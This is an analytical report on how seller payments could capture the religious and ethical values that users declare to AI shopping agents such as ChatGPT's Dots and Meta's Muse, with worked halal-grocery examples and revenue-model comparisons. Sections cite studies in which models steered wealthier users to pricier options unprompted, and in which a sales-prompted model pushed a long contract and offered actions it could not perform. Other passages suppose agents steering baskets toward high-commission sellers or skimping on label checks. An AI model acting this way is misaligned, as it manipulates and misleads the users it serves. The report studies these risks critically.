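# Commercial capture of users' declared values in AI shopping agents

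## How shopping agents use a person's values and who pays them

An AI shopping agent is a program, built on a large language model, that finds and compares products for a person and sometimes pays for them. A conventional shopping site responds to a search term such as "chicken thighs", while an agent can work from standing instructions about a budget, an allergy or a commitment such as keeping halal (following Islamic rules on food), eating vegan or buying fair-trade coffee. A declared value is a religious, ethical or lifestyle commitment that a user has told an agent to respect when shopping.

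When users declare their values, a shopping agent can take over the tedious work of reading ingredient lists and looking up labels. Declared values also reveal which products a user will refuse and which they will go out of their way to buy, which gives sellers good reason to pay for access to that user. Sellers can pay the company that runs the agent (its operator), an organisation that issues labels, or a group that the user trusts. Sellers have captured a value if these payments change how the agent treats it and the user is worse off as a result.

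### The agents in use in December 2026

OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of them use it to compare products and decide what to buy. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below answers, only on the Free plan and the paid Go plan, and relevance and advertisers' bids help determine which ad comes first. OpenAI states that ads do not influence the answers.

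OpenAI's purchasing agents, called Dots, are a separate product. OpenAI launched these always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, on 29 September 2026 for Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay with a token instead of the user's card number, followed on 13 November, initially only for Pro subscribers in the United States (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. American Plus subscribers can now use the Wallet too, though they still approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

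Meta's agent, Muse, came out in the United States on 8 September 2026 and is free for most uses. Two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). Meta says that Muse contains no advertising (The Next Web, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*), but it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

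Neither company yet combines advertising with automated checkout, though no technical barrier prevents either from doing so. ChatGPT's ads run on plans that lack Dots, and Muse has a checkout but no ads.

### From a sentence to a basket

A hypothetical household in the United States keeps halal, avoids products linked to deforestation and lets an agent buy $600 of groceries a month, or $7,200 a year. The process from the household's first instruction to delivery has seven steps: declaration, memory, product criteria, label checks, ranking, presentation and purchase.

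A person may declare their values in one typed sentence, such as "We keep halal, and we don't want anything that destroys forests." ChatGPT users can also put this sentence in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. The agent can also ask questions. OpenAI's shopping research, a slower mode that compiles a buyer's guide over several minutes, starts by asking about budget, features and who the item is for, according to *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). Agents also pick up details that people haven't formally declared. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that can act on details a person mentioned only once, and gives the example of remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

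That example shows how much depends on the memory entry. "Keeps halal" could describe the user, a child or one guest on one evening. The wording also matters, because the same chat could produce "is Muslim", "eats no pork" or "wants halal-certified meat", and each would lead to a different basket. Users can read and edit Muse's memory files, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so a household that thought to check could find and fix a bad entry.

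Next the agent turns the value into product criteria. For a strict commitment, these are value rules, tests that a product passes or fails, such as "no gelatin from pigs". "Halal" requires many such rules. Pork and alcohol are easy to list, but the household's agent also needs rules on how the animal was slaughtered, the enzymes in cheese and the alcohol in vanilla extract. "Nothing that destroys forests" is vaguer, and leaves unclear whether to exclude a chicken that ate soy from cleared land. In practice the language model decides such questions unless the operator or the user has already done so. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives a low-stakes example, in which a user who dislikes clowns asks for dog costumes. ChatGPT may leave out the clown costumes, and OpenAI concedes that this could be a mistake.

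The agent then needs products to check, and most of the information it can find about them originates with sellers. ChatGPT draws on structured data such as prices and descriptions from merchants and other providers, on third-party web content, and on what the model produced before it searched. OpenAI reports that Target, Best Buy and other large retailers have connected to it through a shared technical standard, and that merchants on the shop-hosting platform Shopify are included automatically. PPC Land reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, says it either browses the open web or pulls items from Shopify's catalogue. Some shops are out of reach altogether. Steele noted that Amazon moved to block Muse almost at once. A halal butcher with good meat but a poor website and no product feed may never be considered.

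The next step is checking labels, on which there is little public documentation. To check the household's chicken properly, an agent would need to establish whether the package carries a halal mark, which certifier checked the product against a standard and licensed the mark, whether the certificate is current, and whether this household accepts that certifier. OpenAI does not promise such checks. ChatGPT generates feature labels such as "Budget-friendly" from whatever information it has, and OpenAI warns that these are not "guarantees or verified statements" and advises users to verify that products meet their needs. For shopping research, OpenAI measures accuracy as the share of recommended products that meet the user's requirements, but its examples of requirements are price, colour, material and specifications, which product pages normally state. It names electronics, beauty, home and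 garden, kitchen appliances and sports as strong categories, but not groceries.

Ranking puts the remaining products in order. When several merchants offer the same item, OpenAI says it ranks them by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. It expects to personalise this order further. OpenAI also says product results are not ads. An earlier version of its *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* added that partnerships did not influence the results. The current version omits that statement, and OpenAI does not explain the change on the page. The omission does not prove anything about how ranking works today, but an auditor would want to ask about it.

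At the presentation step, the user sees a few products with short titles, labels and review summaries. ChatGPT may rewrite merchants' titles to make them easier to read. This helps with most goods, but a shortened title could easily omit the halal certifier's name, which may be the detail this household most needs. On plans with ads, the ads appear below the products.

The last step is the purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Muse also asks for approval before it buys. According to PPC Land, its designers chose to interrupt only for actions that are hard to undo, because constant prompts train people to approve everything. They are probably right, and for the same reason approval does little to protect a declared value. A parent looking at forty grocery items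 on a phone will notice a wrong total or a second bag of rice but won't look up the certificate behind the chicken stock. Steele reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to pre-approve purchases within limits on spending, category or time, which could reduce even this check. The household's $600 arrangement would fit such limits well, though in December 2026 the household would still have to approve each order.

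### Strict rules, matters of degree and loyalty to a group

Users' declared values differ in what satisfies them, so an agent that treats them all as "preferences" will get many wrong.

Halal, kosher (Jewish dietary law) and vegan commitments usually work as strict rules. A product passes or fails, and no discount makes up for a failure. The agent should therefore filter out forbidden products before it ranks the rest, so that price or popularity cannot bring them back into the results. Even strict rules can be interpreted differently. Muslims disagree about whether an animal may be stunned before slaughter, for instance, so two observant households may need different filters. Once a household has settled on its interpretation, the agent should not trade it off against anything.

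Carbon emissions and animal welfare are matters of degree. Nearly all food causes some emissions, and hens' living conditions range from terrible to quite good. The agent needs to score each product and, harder, estimate how much extra this user will pay for something like eggs from better-kept hens. People rarely state a number, so the agent fills one in, and hardly anyone would notice if it favored a particular seller. A concern about deforestation can be either a rule or a weighting. Our household might mean "no palm oil at all" or "prefer the lower-risk option when it costs about the same".

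Users may also shop out of loyalty to a group. Some people try to buy from Christian-owned or Black-owned firms, and others boycott companies over their conduct or their ties to a country. These shoppers care about who gets the money, so two identical tins of chickpeas may be completely different to them because of who owns the shop. To tell the tins apart, the agent needs facts about ownership, which can change overnight in an acquisition. It also needs to know how far up a chain of parent companies the user's concern extends.

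An agent can also infer one kind of value from another without being asked. The household has said that it keeps halal, but not that it prefers Muslim-owned businesses. An agent that starts to favour those businesses attributes to the household a loyalty it never declared, and the businesses would have good reason to encourage this.

### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can see price and colour before paying, and they learn about taste and durability through use. A credence attribute is one they cannot check even after use, and a standard example is whether a repair recommended by a mechanic was necessary. How an animal was slaughtered is also a credence attribute. A laboratory can test a sausage for traces of pork, but no test of a chicken breast can show whether anyone said a blessing over the bird. Buyers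 also cannot tell by taste whether cocoa came from a cleared forest.

Some declared values are easier to check than others. A vegan can check an ingredient list, except for entries like "natural flavourings" that don't specify their source. Company registers and news reports can settle some questions of ownership. But most of what people with religious or ethical commitments care about is a product's history, and the only record of it that comes with the product is paperwork.

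This removes the usual threat of losing repeat customers. A shop may sell wrongly labelled halal chicken for years to customers who would have left over sour milk. Agents have the same problem, because star ratings reflect taste and delivery times, and OpenAI does not verify them. In shopping research, users can mark an item "More like this" or "Not interested", which helps when choosing a lamp but is almost useless for judging a slaughterhouse. An operator's satisfaction scores could therefore rise even if its agent broke the household's rule every week.

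### What sellers can buy

Since the buyer depends on signals, a seller can pay to influence them. In paid placement, a seller pays the operator for a position or mention in the results, which affects ranking and presentation. An organic result is one that the agent chose without regard to payment. ChatGPT's ads are paid placements that are clearly separated from organic results. A commission, which a seller pays for each completed sale, can have a similar effect if the ranking takes it into account.

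Another kind of payment is seller-paid certification, in which the business being inspected chooses and pays its own certifier. This money can affect the label an agent checks, though it may never reach the agent's operator. A certifier that depends on these fees has a reason to be lenient, although charging them is not improper in itself, since inspectors need wages. An agent that treats all halal marks as equal will pass any leniency on to the household.

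The third thing a company can buy is a community's endorsement. A grocery chain might pay a mosque, a charity or a membership group to recommend it. This is affinity marketing, which means selling through a group whose members share a faith, cause or identity, usually with a payment to the group. An endorsement can affect an earlier step in the agent's process than the other two purchases can. If the agent treats "recommended by our mosque" as evidence of what halal means to this family, the payment has influenced the criteria the agent uses to choose products.

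### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when sellers' payments change how an agent interprets, checks or serves a user's declared value, and the change leaves the user worse off.

Testing the condition about cause means running the household's chicken order many times with the same products, prices and labels, varying only what one producer pays. The agent's payment sensitivity is the change in how often it recommends that producer's chicken. If this change is zero, the payment did not affect the recommendation.

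The condition about harm uses the user's own declaration as the standard. The household loses if it gets chicken that breaks its rule, or a product with a worse record on forests than the one it would otherwise have got. It also loses if it pays a dollar more for an equally good item because the more expensive one was sponsored. That purchase breaks no rule, but the seller has still profited from the household's commitment through its agent.

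Plenty of paid matching passes this test. For example, a new halal butcher might buy a clearly marked ad for chicken that meets a household's standard and costs less than its usual brand. If the family would not otherwise have heard of the shop, the payment changed what they saw and left them better off. Payment sensitivity alone therefore does not establish capture, and a regulator who banned everything with non-zero payment sensitivity would also ban this ad.

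Honest error fails the other condition, because no seller's money played a part in it. For example, an agent may approve turkey bacon because it contains no pork and overlook how the turkey was slaughtered. This mistake still counts towards the value-breach rate, the share of recommendations or purchases that break a user's value rule, and it wrongs the family just as much. But better data or a better-written rule will fix it, whereas capture tends to come back as long as someone is paying.

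Capture can happen without anyone intending it. A ranking system that learns from commission revenue could drift towards loose interpretations of "halal" without any employee choosing them. Capture can also happen without the operator receiving anything, because fees can make an outside certifier lenient and its certification unreliable.

An honest error becomes capture if the operator keeps it because it is profitable. Suppose engineers discover the turkey-bacon mistake, see that the loose reading brings in commissions from a hundred uncertified brands, and leave it alone. This is capture, because payment now explains why the reading persists. Yet the comparison above could miss it. Changing one brand's payment would not change the results, because the rule favours all hundred brands alike. To find the capture, an auditor would need the record of how the operator chose the rule and what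 it knew about the revenue at the time.

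## Estimating what a declared value is worth to sellers

Safeguards cost money and can make an agent more tedious to use, so a builder or regulator should first estimate how much sellers could gain from a declared value. Few sellers will bother to capture a value that makes a recommendation worth only a few cents more to them, but if the gain is large, they will keep looking for ways around the operator's safeguards.

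### The most a seller will pay

A seller who pays for a recommendation buys a chance of a sale. The most it can pay without expecting to lose money is:

*maximum payment per recommendation = chance of a sale × profit on the sale*

The figures in this example are invented. If a chicken producer knows nothing about a shopper, a recommendation has a 2% chance of leading to a sale with a $4 profit, so it is worth up to $0.08 to the producer. If the shopper has told the agent that they keep halal, and the chicken qualifies, the chance rises to 10% and the profit to $5, so the recommendation is worth up to $0.50. That is about six times as much, mostly because a sale is more likely.

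A filter can raise a product's chance of being bought from 2% to 10% by removing competitors, even if the customer wants the product no more than before. Suppose fifty chicken products are equally likely to win an order, so each has a 2% chance. If the household's halal filter leaves only ten of them, each of those ten has a 10% chance.

Both numbers in the formula need adjusting for use on real data. The chance should count only sales the producer would not have made anyway, because it gains nothing by paying for the others. The profit should be what remains after all costs, including certification fees, and should include repeat orders. A household that reorders the same chicken every month brings in $60 of profit a year rather than $5, which raises the ceiling from $0.50 to $6. Sellers will usually pay less than the ceiling, and how much less depends on their competitors and the auction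 rules.

A dishonest producer can pay more for a recommendation than an honest one. Suppose proper slaughter and inspection cost $1 a bird. A producer that skips them and still passes as halal earns $6 a sale instead of $5, so it can pay up to $0.60 for a recommendation that is worth $0.50 to its honest rival.

### Fair trade coffee and charity auctions

The best evidence that shoppers act on an ethical label comes from supermarket coffee. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira report two experiments they ran in 2008 and 2009 in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, using the two best-selling fair trade coffees in the bulk bins. In the label experiment, each store's bins carried a Fair Trade label for four weeks and a similar-looking placebo label with only the brand name for another four, in random order. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

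In the price experiment, the researchers raised the price of two coffees by $1 a pound and told shoppers that the higher price supported fair trade. The more expensive coffee sold as well at $12.99 as it had at $11.99, but sales of the cheaper one fell by more than 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99.

Suppose the chain had been earning $4 a pound on each coffee. The extra dollar would raise profit on the more expensive coffee by 25%. On the cheaper one, the chain would earn $5 a pound but sell only 70% as much, so it would make $3.50 for every $4 it made before. The estimate for the more expensive coffee is imprecise. At the pessimistic end of the researchers' range, the price rise would have cut sales by about 13%, but with a $4 margin it would still have raised profit.

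These are averages over everyone who bought coffee, most of whom probably had no strong views about the label. If a fifth of sales went to people who cared about it and everyone else ignored it, a 10% overall rise would mean those people bought 50% more. Someone who tells an agent to buy fair trade presumably belongs to that fifth, so the store average may well understate what their declaration is worth. But the chain was relatively expensive and known for supporting social causes. In a survey of about 450 of its shoppers, 90% could identify what the Fair Trade label represented, while in a 2007 market survey only 23% of American consumers recognised the logo. I would not expect the same rise in sales at a discount supermarket.

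In an earlier experiment by Michael Hiscox and Nicholas Smyth in a New York store, sales of towels and candles rose by about 10% with a fair-labour label, and by 16 to 33% when the label came with a price increase of 10 to 20%. These figures are not a reliable guide for sellers, because Hainmueller and his co-authors, Hiscox among them, later wrote that the design could not separate the label's effect from other differences between products and over time.

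Research on charity-linked goods covers a much wider range of products. *A Greater Price for a Greater Good?* (Elfenbein and McManus, 2010) matched 723 eBay auctions that gave part or all of the price to charity with 1,710 ordinary auctions of the same items at about the same time. Including shipping, buyers paid about 6% more in the charity auctions. The premium was 5% when the seller donated a tenth of the price and 7% when the seller donated all of it. The study adjusted for differences in seller ratings and auction format, but sellers chose whether to donate, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

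A higher price does not always mean a higher profit. If an item that normally sells for $100 sells for $105 and a tenth of the price goes to charity, the seller keeps $94.50 before fees and taxes. The premium covers only about half the donation, so an honest seller has nothing extra to spend on recommendations. A seller who collected the premium but never made the donation would keep $5 more than from a normal sale.

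The premium also depended on the item's price. In auctions where sellers donated all the proceeds, it fell from about 13% for the cheapest quarter of items to about 2% for the most expensive quarter, but in dollars it stayed between $2 and $3. A builder who applied a fixed percentage to both coffee and laptops would therefore badly overestimate the incentive on laptops.

For the other half of the formula, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found in *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace* that a charity link raised an item's chance of selling by 6 to 14 percentage points. They suggest this was partly because buyers took the link as a sign of a good seller. The estimate is for a sale to anyone on eBay, so it can't be used directly in a formula about one shopper.

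### Halal, kosher and vegan goods

There seems to be no store experiment of similar quality for halal, kosher or vegan food. Researchers planned to measure what certificates are worth to merchants on Indonesian food-delivery platforms, but the partnership fell through, according to J-PAL's *Promoting the Growth of MSMEs in E-Commerce via Effective Quality Signaling*.

Most available figures on halal come from surveys. *Credence quality coordination and consumers' willingness-to-pay for certified halal labelled meat* reports a survey of 202 Muslims in Belgium. The average stated premium was 13%, and more people were willing to pay it at an Islamic butcher than at a supermarket. In *Willingness-to-Pay for Halal and Branded Poultry in Northern Mozambique*, Creasey and Nalley (2021) asked 312 people to choose between pictures of frozen chickens at different prices. They estimated that Muslims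 would pay 19% more for halal, and found no premium among non-Muslims. The choices were hypothetical, the survey took place during Ramadan, and the estimate for Muslims was only weakly significant.

By contrast, an experiment in Indonesia that gave participants real incentives found that university members valued non-halal products more highly, relative to their price, than halal ones (Permana, Nuryakin and Nusantara, 2025, *Eliciting the reservation price of halal product*). Perhaps people give little thought to halal status where most food is halal.

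However, the premium over non-halal meat doesn't show what a halal declaration is worth to sellers if the household treats halal as a strict rule. The amount such a household will pay for a halal chicken depends on the price of other halal chickens, or on its willingness to eat something else, such as lentils. The declaration can therefore be worth a lot to a seller even if halal chicken costs no more than other chicken, because it rules out most competitors.

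Sales data on certified sellers are hard to interpret. *The impacts of food certificate adoption on e-commerce income* reports that small online food sellers with halal certificates earn two to three times as much as those without, after a statistical correction for differences between the groups. But the same analysis finds that sellers with a food-safety certificate earn 78% less from e-commerce, which casts doubt on the correction. Progressive Grocer's *Studies Shine Spotlight on Growing Kosher Market* cites an industry estimate that kosher consumers spend about $1,000 a year more than the average buyer. That difference could reflect larger families or more expensive food, and it doesn't measure profit.

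An operator can make a better estimate by using its own records to compare how often users with and without a declared value buy the same recommended product. It can also ask sellers for their margins. A regulator could request both figures.

### What people say and what they buy

People often claim to care more about ethical shopping than their purchases suggest. Hainmueller and his co-authors cite a 2006 survey in which more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for fair trade. When they raised the price by a dollar, many buyers of the cheaper coffee stopped buying it.

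The size of this gap varies with the declared value. *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Organic and Animal Welfare Product Attributes* (Lai and Yue, 2020) compared store scanner data with earlier experiments. The premium for organic eggs was about the same in both, but the premium for animal welfare was much smaller in the store data. *Essays on Quality Certification in Food and Agricultural Markets* (Adalja, 2017) found no change in price or sales when American products gained a label certifying that they contained no genetically modified ingredients. A seller would have little reason to pay for access to shoppers who declared a preference for such products, unless those shoppers behaved very differently from the average customer.

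The gap weakens the incentive when users override their own declarations at the checkout, but it has to be very wide to remove the incentive altogether. In the invented chicken producer's case, if six in ten people who declare a value shop exactly like everyone else, a recommendation to any of those six is worth $0.08 and a recommendation to any of the other four is worth $0.50. The average is about $0.25, which is still about three times the value of a recommendation to an unknown shopper.

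Agents may also narrow the gap between what people say they value and what they buy. A supermarket shopper has to choose eggs from better-kept hens again every week, with cheaper eggs on the next shelf. An agent with a standing instruction makes that choice by default, and the user may never see the cheaper eggs. Sellers would then be paying for access to what people said they wanted, which is often more generous than what they would have bought themselves. Estimates from ordinary shops could therefore be too low for agents, though no one appears to have measured this effect.

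### Higher prices for committed buyers

Sellers can charge more when buyers are less likely to leave. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Hainmueller and his co-authors estimated an elasticity of about −4 for coffee without the fair trade message, so a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 4%. In the standard model, a seller facing that elasticity makes the most profit by charging a third more than cost, or $12 a pound for coffee that costs the seller $9. If committed buyers have an elasticity of −3, the most profitable price to charge them is $13.50, and profit per pound rises from $3 to $4.50.

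Competition limits the premium sellers can charge. Ten halal producers can undercut one another as ordinary producers do, and the household may pay no premium. If only one delivers to the household, it can charge almost as much as the household would pay to avoid a trip to the butcher.

Evidence that sellers exploit commitment this way is mixed. Before the coffee experiment, the grocery chain charged the same for its fair trade coffees as for similar uncertified ones, which was apparently common among American retailers. Organic food, however, does cost more. *Estimating and Investigating Organic Premiums for Retail-Level Food Products* puts the premium at about 30% for bagged carrots and over 70% for milk. Some of that covers higher farming costs, and we can't tell from the premiums alone how much is extra profit.

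To charge a particular person more, a seller needs information about that person. Staples.com, for example, varied its prices by users' estimated location and their distance from competing stores, according to a 2012 newspaper investigation cited in *Private Again* (2026). The paper argues that AI agents could end such practices because a seller dealing with an anonymous agent has no identity to profile. Anonymity may work for location or browsing history, but it works less well for a declared value, since an agent that asks for halal chicken reveals the relevant fact in the request.

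The way an agent shops can also reveal how much its user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model buy headphones for imaginary consumers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. The model received only a description of each person, such as a consultant who travels often, and talked to a seller's agent. A second model then read the conversation and guessed the maximum price. Its guesses rose almost dollar for dollar with the true price and were off by $48 on average. The profiles differed in spending power, not in faith or ethics. Sellers could use the same method on buyers with religious or ethical commitments, but the experiment does not show that they do.

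A user's own agent can lead them to spend more even when every shopper faces the same prices. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from invented users with different finances. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users without being told to. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference on flights between Denver and Chicago was $198. Blocking access to financial information removed most of the gap.

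These researchers tested wealth, and a similar test for declared values would be easy to run. If an agent treats "keeps halal" as a sign that the household will pay more, it may pass over the cheapest qualifying chicken even if no seller pays it to. As with the turkey bacon, an operator that earns commissions would have a reason not to correct the error.

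## Choosing how the agent earns money

An operator that profits from a mistake has a reason not to fix it, so a builder should decide how the agent earns money before designing anything else. The money can come from user subscriptions, separate and labelled ads, seller commissions at varying or uniform rates, or an employer or public body. Many operators will combine these, so an auditor should ask for a list of all revenue sources, not only the largest.

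### Subscriptions

A subscription earns the operator the same amount whichever chicken the household buys. At $20 a month, the price of the cheapest ChatGPT plan with Dots, the household would pay $240 a year, or about 3% of its grocery bill. If the operator has no other income, no seller's money can affect the criteria, the label checks or the ranking.

An operator paid by subscription still gains by doing less work. Looking up the certificates behind forty products takes more computing than reading their titles, and the household can't tell whether the agent checked the certificates, so the agent may skimp on label checks. That would be negligence rather than capture, but it would still raise the value-breach rate. Users also pay the full cost of a subscription, and people who can't afford one will probably use a free agent that somebody else funds.

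Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has committed to earning money through subscriptions and business contracts. Its *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, rules out ads in conversations and product placements that users didn't ask for. In its example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would explore the causes, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic accepts that other companies may reasonably decide differently, and says it will explain its reasons if it revisits the policy.

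The statement does not rule out commissions. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, but says the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings with a third party. A household that orders chicken has initiated the purchase, so a fee from the producer would arguably comply. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic could earn money from such purchases. A builder who adopts a similar policy should say whether it covers commissions.

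### Separate, labelled ads

OpenAI argues that ads pay for the computing behind ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, so more people can use a better product. It promises what it calls answer independence. According to OpenAI, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the model's responses. By default, the model cannot see which ads a user gets. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools.

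If OpenAI keeps this promise, advertisers' payments affect only the presentation step. The household would get its unsponsored list of halal chicken with an ad underneath. That ad could still be for chicken that breaks the household's rule, because OpenAI says it selects ads by relevance, expected outcomes and bids, and does not mention checking them against a user's commitments. Advertisers will try to recover what they pay through their prices, including from shoppers who have never used ChatGPT.

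OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how ads affect a company over time. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the rest of the product reward an operator for keeping people in the app, and that this separation tends to weaken once revenue targets depend on ads. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

The early evidence doesn't settle whether ads bias ChatGPT's answers. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But users who couldn't detect a bias would go on trusting the answers. A better test would measure how much ad spending changes the organic results. The effect should be zero if OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers holds.

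Even a perfect score would not cover every way that advertising can affect a household's choices. For example, a product team might raise ad revenue by cutting the organic list from six items to three, so that more people look at the ad. The household would lose three options even though no advertiser had bought a better organic position.

### Commissions that vary by seller

Variable commissions can distort more decisions than ads, because the operator earns money only when the user buys, and earns more from some products than others. A loose definition of halal includes more brands that pay high commissions, a lenient label check keeps them in, and the agent can then rank them at the top. At the purchase step, the operator earns nothing if the agent truthfully reports that no available chicken meets the household's standard.

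Meta plans to charge commissions, though they may not vary by seller. Zuckerberg told the technology newsletter Sources in September 2026 that Meta would eventually "take a very small cut of whatever the transaction is". Meta's launch announcement mentions free use and paid plans but no such cut. Zuckerberg argues that Meta can give most people a capable agent for free and recover the cost from sales. He is betting that Muse will "make you money and save you money", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that he also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Meta does not appear to have announced a rate or said whether every seller will pay the same one. Whether the rate varies by seller matters more to the household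 than how large it is.

To see why, suppose that some sellers pay the operator 2% and others 10%, and that both kinds of seller offer every product in the household's $600 basket at the same price. The table shows what the operator earns each month.

| Arrangement | No steering | A quarter of the basket steered | Whole basket steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions of 2% to 10% | $12 | $24 | $60 |
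| Flat 3% commission | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| $20 subscription | $20 | $20 | $20 |

With variable commissions, the operator can double its income by moving $150 of groceries to the high-paying sellers. It needs to move only $75 to match the flat commission. Across a million such households, steering a quarter of each basket would bring in an extra $144 million a year, which gives the operator a large incentive to tune the ranking in those sellers' favor.

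Prices are equal in the example, but they would probably not stay equal. A producer that sells a chicken for $10 and pays a 2% commission keeps $9.80. To keep the same amount after paying 10%, it would have to charge $10.89. Variable commissions also favour dishonest producers. The producer in the earlier example that skipped proper slaughter and inspection could offer up to a dollar more in commission per bird than its honest rival.

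### What estate agents do when commissions differ

American home sales are a close parallel. The seller traditionally pays a commission, part of which goes to the buyer's agent. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. Buyers' agents could see the commission on each home, but buyers could not.

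Homes with a commission of less than 2.5% for the buyer's agent were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. The differences in pay were small. The commission on most of these homes was 2%, so on a $400,000 house the buyer's side would typically have earned $2,000 less, and the agent would have shared that loss with their firm.

To check whether low-commission homes were simply worse, or their sellers more patient, the researchers compared listings of the same property at different times and listings by the same seller. To rule out lazy listing agents, they compared homes that one agent had listed in the same year for almost the same pay, but with different commissions for the buyer's agent. Low commissions still went with worse results. Homes paying more than 2.5% sold fastest and were most likely to sell, followed by those paying exactly 2.5%, then those paying less. Steering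 explains this pattern better than the alternatives do, although the study was not a randomised experiment.

A shopping agent can steer users by choosing which products to show them, much as an estate agent can steer buyers by choosing which homes to show. A household buying groceries might be easier to steer than a home buyer, because few people inspect groceries as carefully as a house.

### How the operator's incentive reaches the model

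A language model earns nothing from a sale, so the operator's financial interest can affect the model's behaviour only through something the operator controls, such as its training, its instructions or a ranking score that includes payment. One might hope that general-purpose assistants are too cautious to push products even if the operator wants them to.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, November 2026) gives some support to the idea that AI assistants are cautious by default. Tannenbaum searched the first replies in 56 older conversations in which people explicitly wanted to buy something. Recommendation phrases appeared in 24 of the replies and qualifications such as "it depends" in 32, but none contained a sales phrase such as "add to cart". In newer data from GPT-5.4, sales phrases were absent from answers to requests for a recommendation, but appeared in nearly 10% of answers when the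 prompt mentioned buying or booking. Counting phrases is a crude method, since a reply can heavily favour one brand without using a sales phrase.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the caution is easy to remove. Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, five invented shopping scenarios, instructing it once to act as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, and the assistant did so in two. Both versions chose the right product clearly in only three. In a scenario where the buyer might outgrow an office after six months, the assistant gave an indecisive answer, while the sales version recommended a 24-month contract. The sales version also offered to do things it had no tools for, such as shipping a cable.

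The study ran each of its five scenarios only once, which is too few runs to show how often this happens, and it used a model far weaker than those now in use. It also didn't vary commissions or test whether users noticed any steering. Tannenbaum's company is commercially associated with Javo, a sales agent, and the paper argues that merchants need specialised agents of this kind. It cites a company field study in which Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, converted 21.6% more engaged visitors into customers than a leading general model with the same tools. If that result is right, a commercial motive can also be trained into a model, and an auditor who reads only the model's instructions would miss it.

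### One commission rate for everyone

A flat commission rate removes the reward for swapping one product for another at the same price. The operator still gains a little when the household spends more. At 3%, choosing a $12 chicken over a $10 one earns the operator an extra six cents, and making the whole basket 10% more expensive earns it an extra $1.80 a month. Steering the whole basket under variable commissions earned it $48.

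The flat rate protects the earlier steps less well. A loose halal rule lets more products qualify and leads to fewer abandoned orders, so the operator still has a reason to prefer it.

The arrangement also works only if every seller in the comparison pays. If a small halal butcher pays nothing and the supermarkets pay 3%, the commission is variable again, and the operator earns $1.50 less whenever a $50 order goes to the butcher. The operator could add a visible 3% service charge to orders from shops that don't pay. It would then earn the same either way, though the household may resent the charge. The contract should also forbid bonuses, "marketing support" and other side payments, which could make the operator's earnings depend on the seller again.

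A fixed fee per order would remove the operator's reward for more expensive baskets. With four orders a month, $4.50 an order brings in the same $18, but the operator now gains by splitting one order into two. Sellers pay the fee either way and will pass on what they can. Some with thin margins may refuse to take part, and the household then can't buy from those shops through the agent.

### Payment by an employer or public body

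An employer could offer a shopping agent as a benefit, and a city or a public health service could fund one for residents. Sellers would have no direct influence over such an agent, but the funder would have its own interests. An employer that pays towards staff groceries might want the agent to favour cheap products. A health service might push low-salt food on people who asked only for halal food. A public body might also adopt one official definition of halal to avoid arguments, even though observant Muslims disagree about whether meat from stunned animals is halal.

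These pressures affect the product criteria most. They don't count as capture unless a seller is paying, but they can override a declared value just as thoroughly. Sellers could also lobby the funder for a place on an approved list, which would restore their influence. Taxpayers pay for a public scheme, and employees may pay for part of an employer's scheme through lower wages. Employees also have good reason to keep their religion from their employer.

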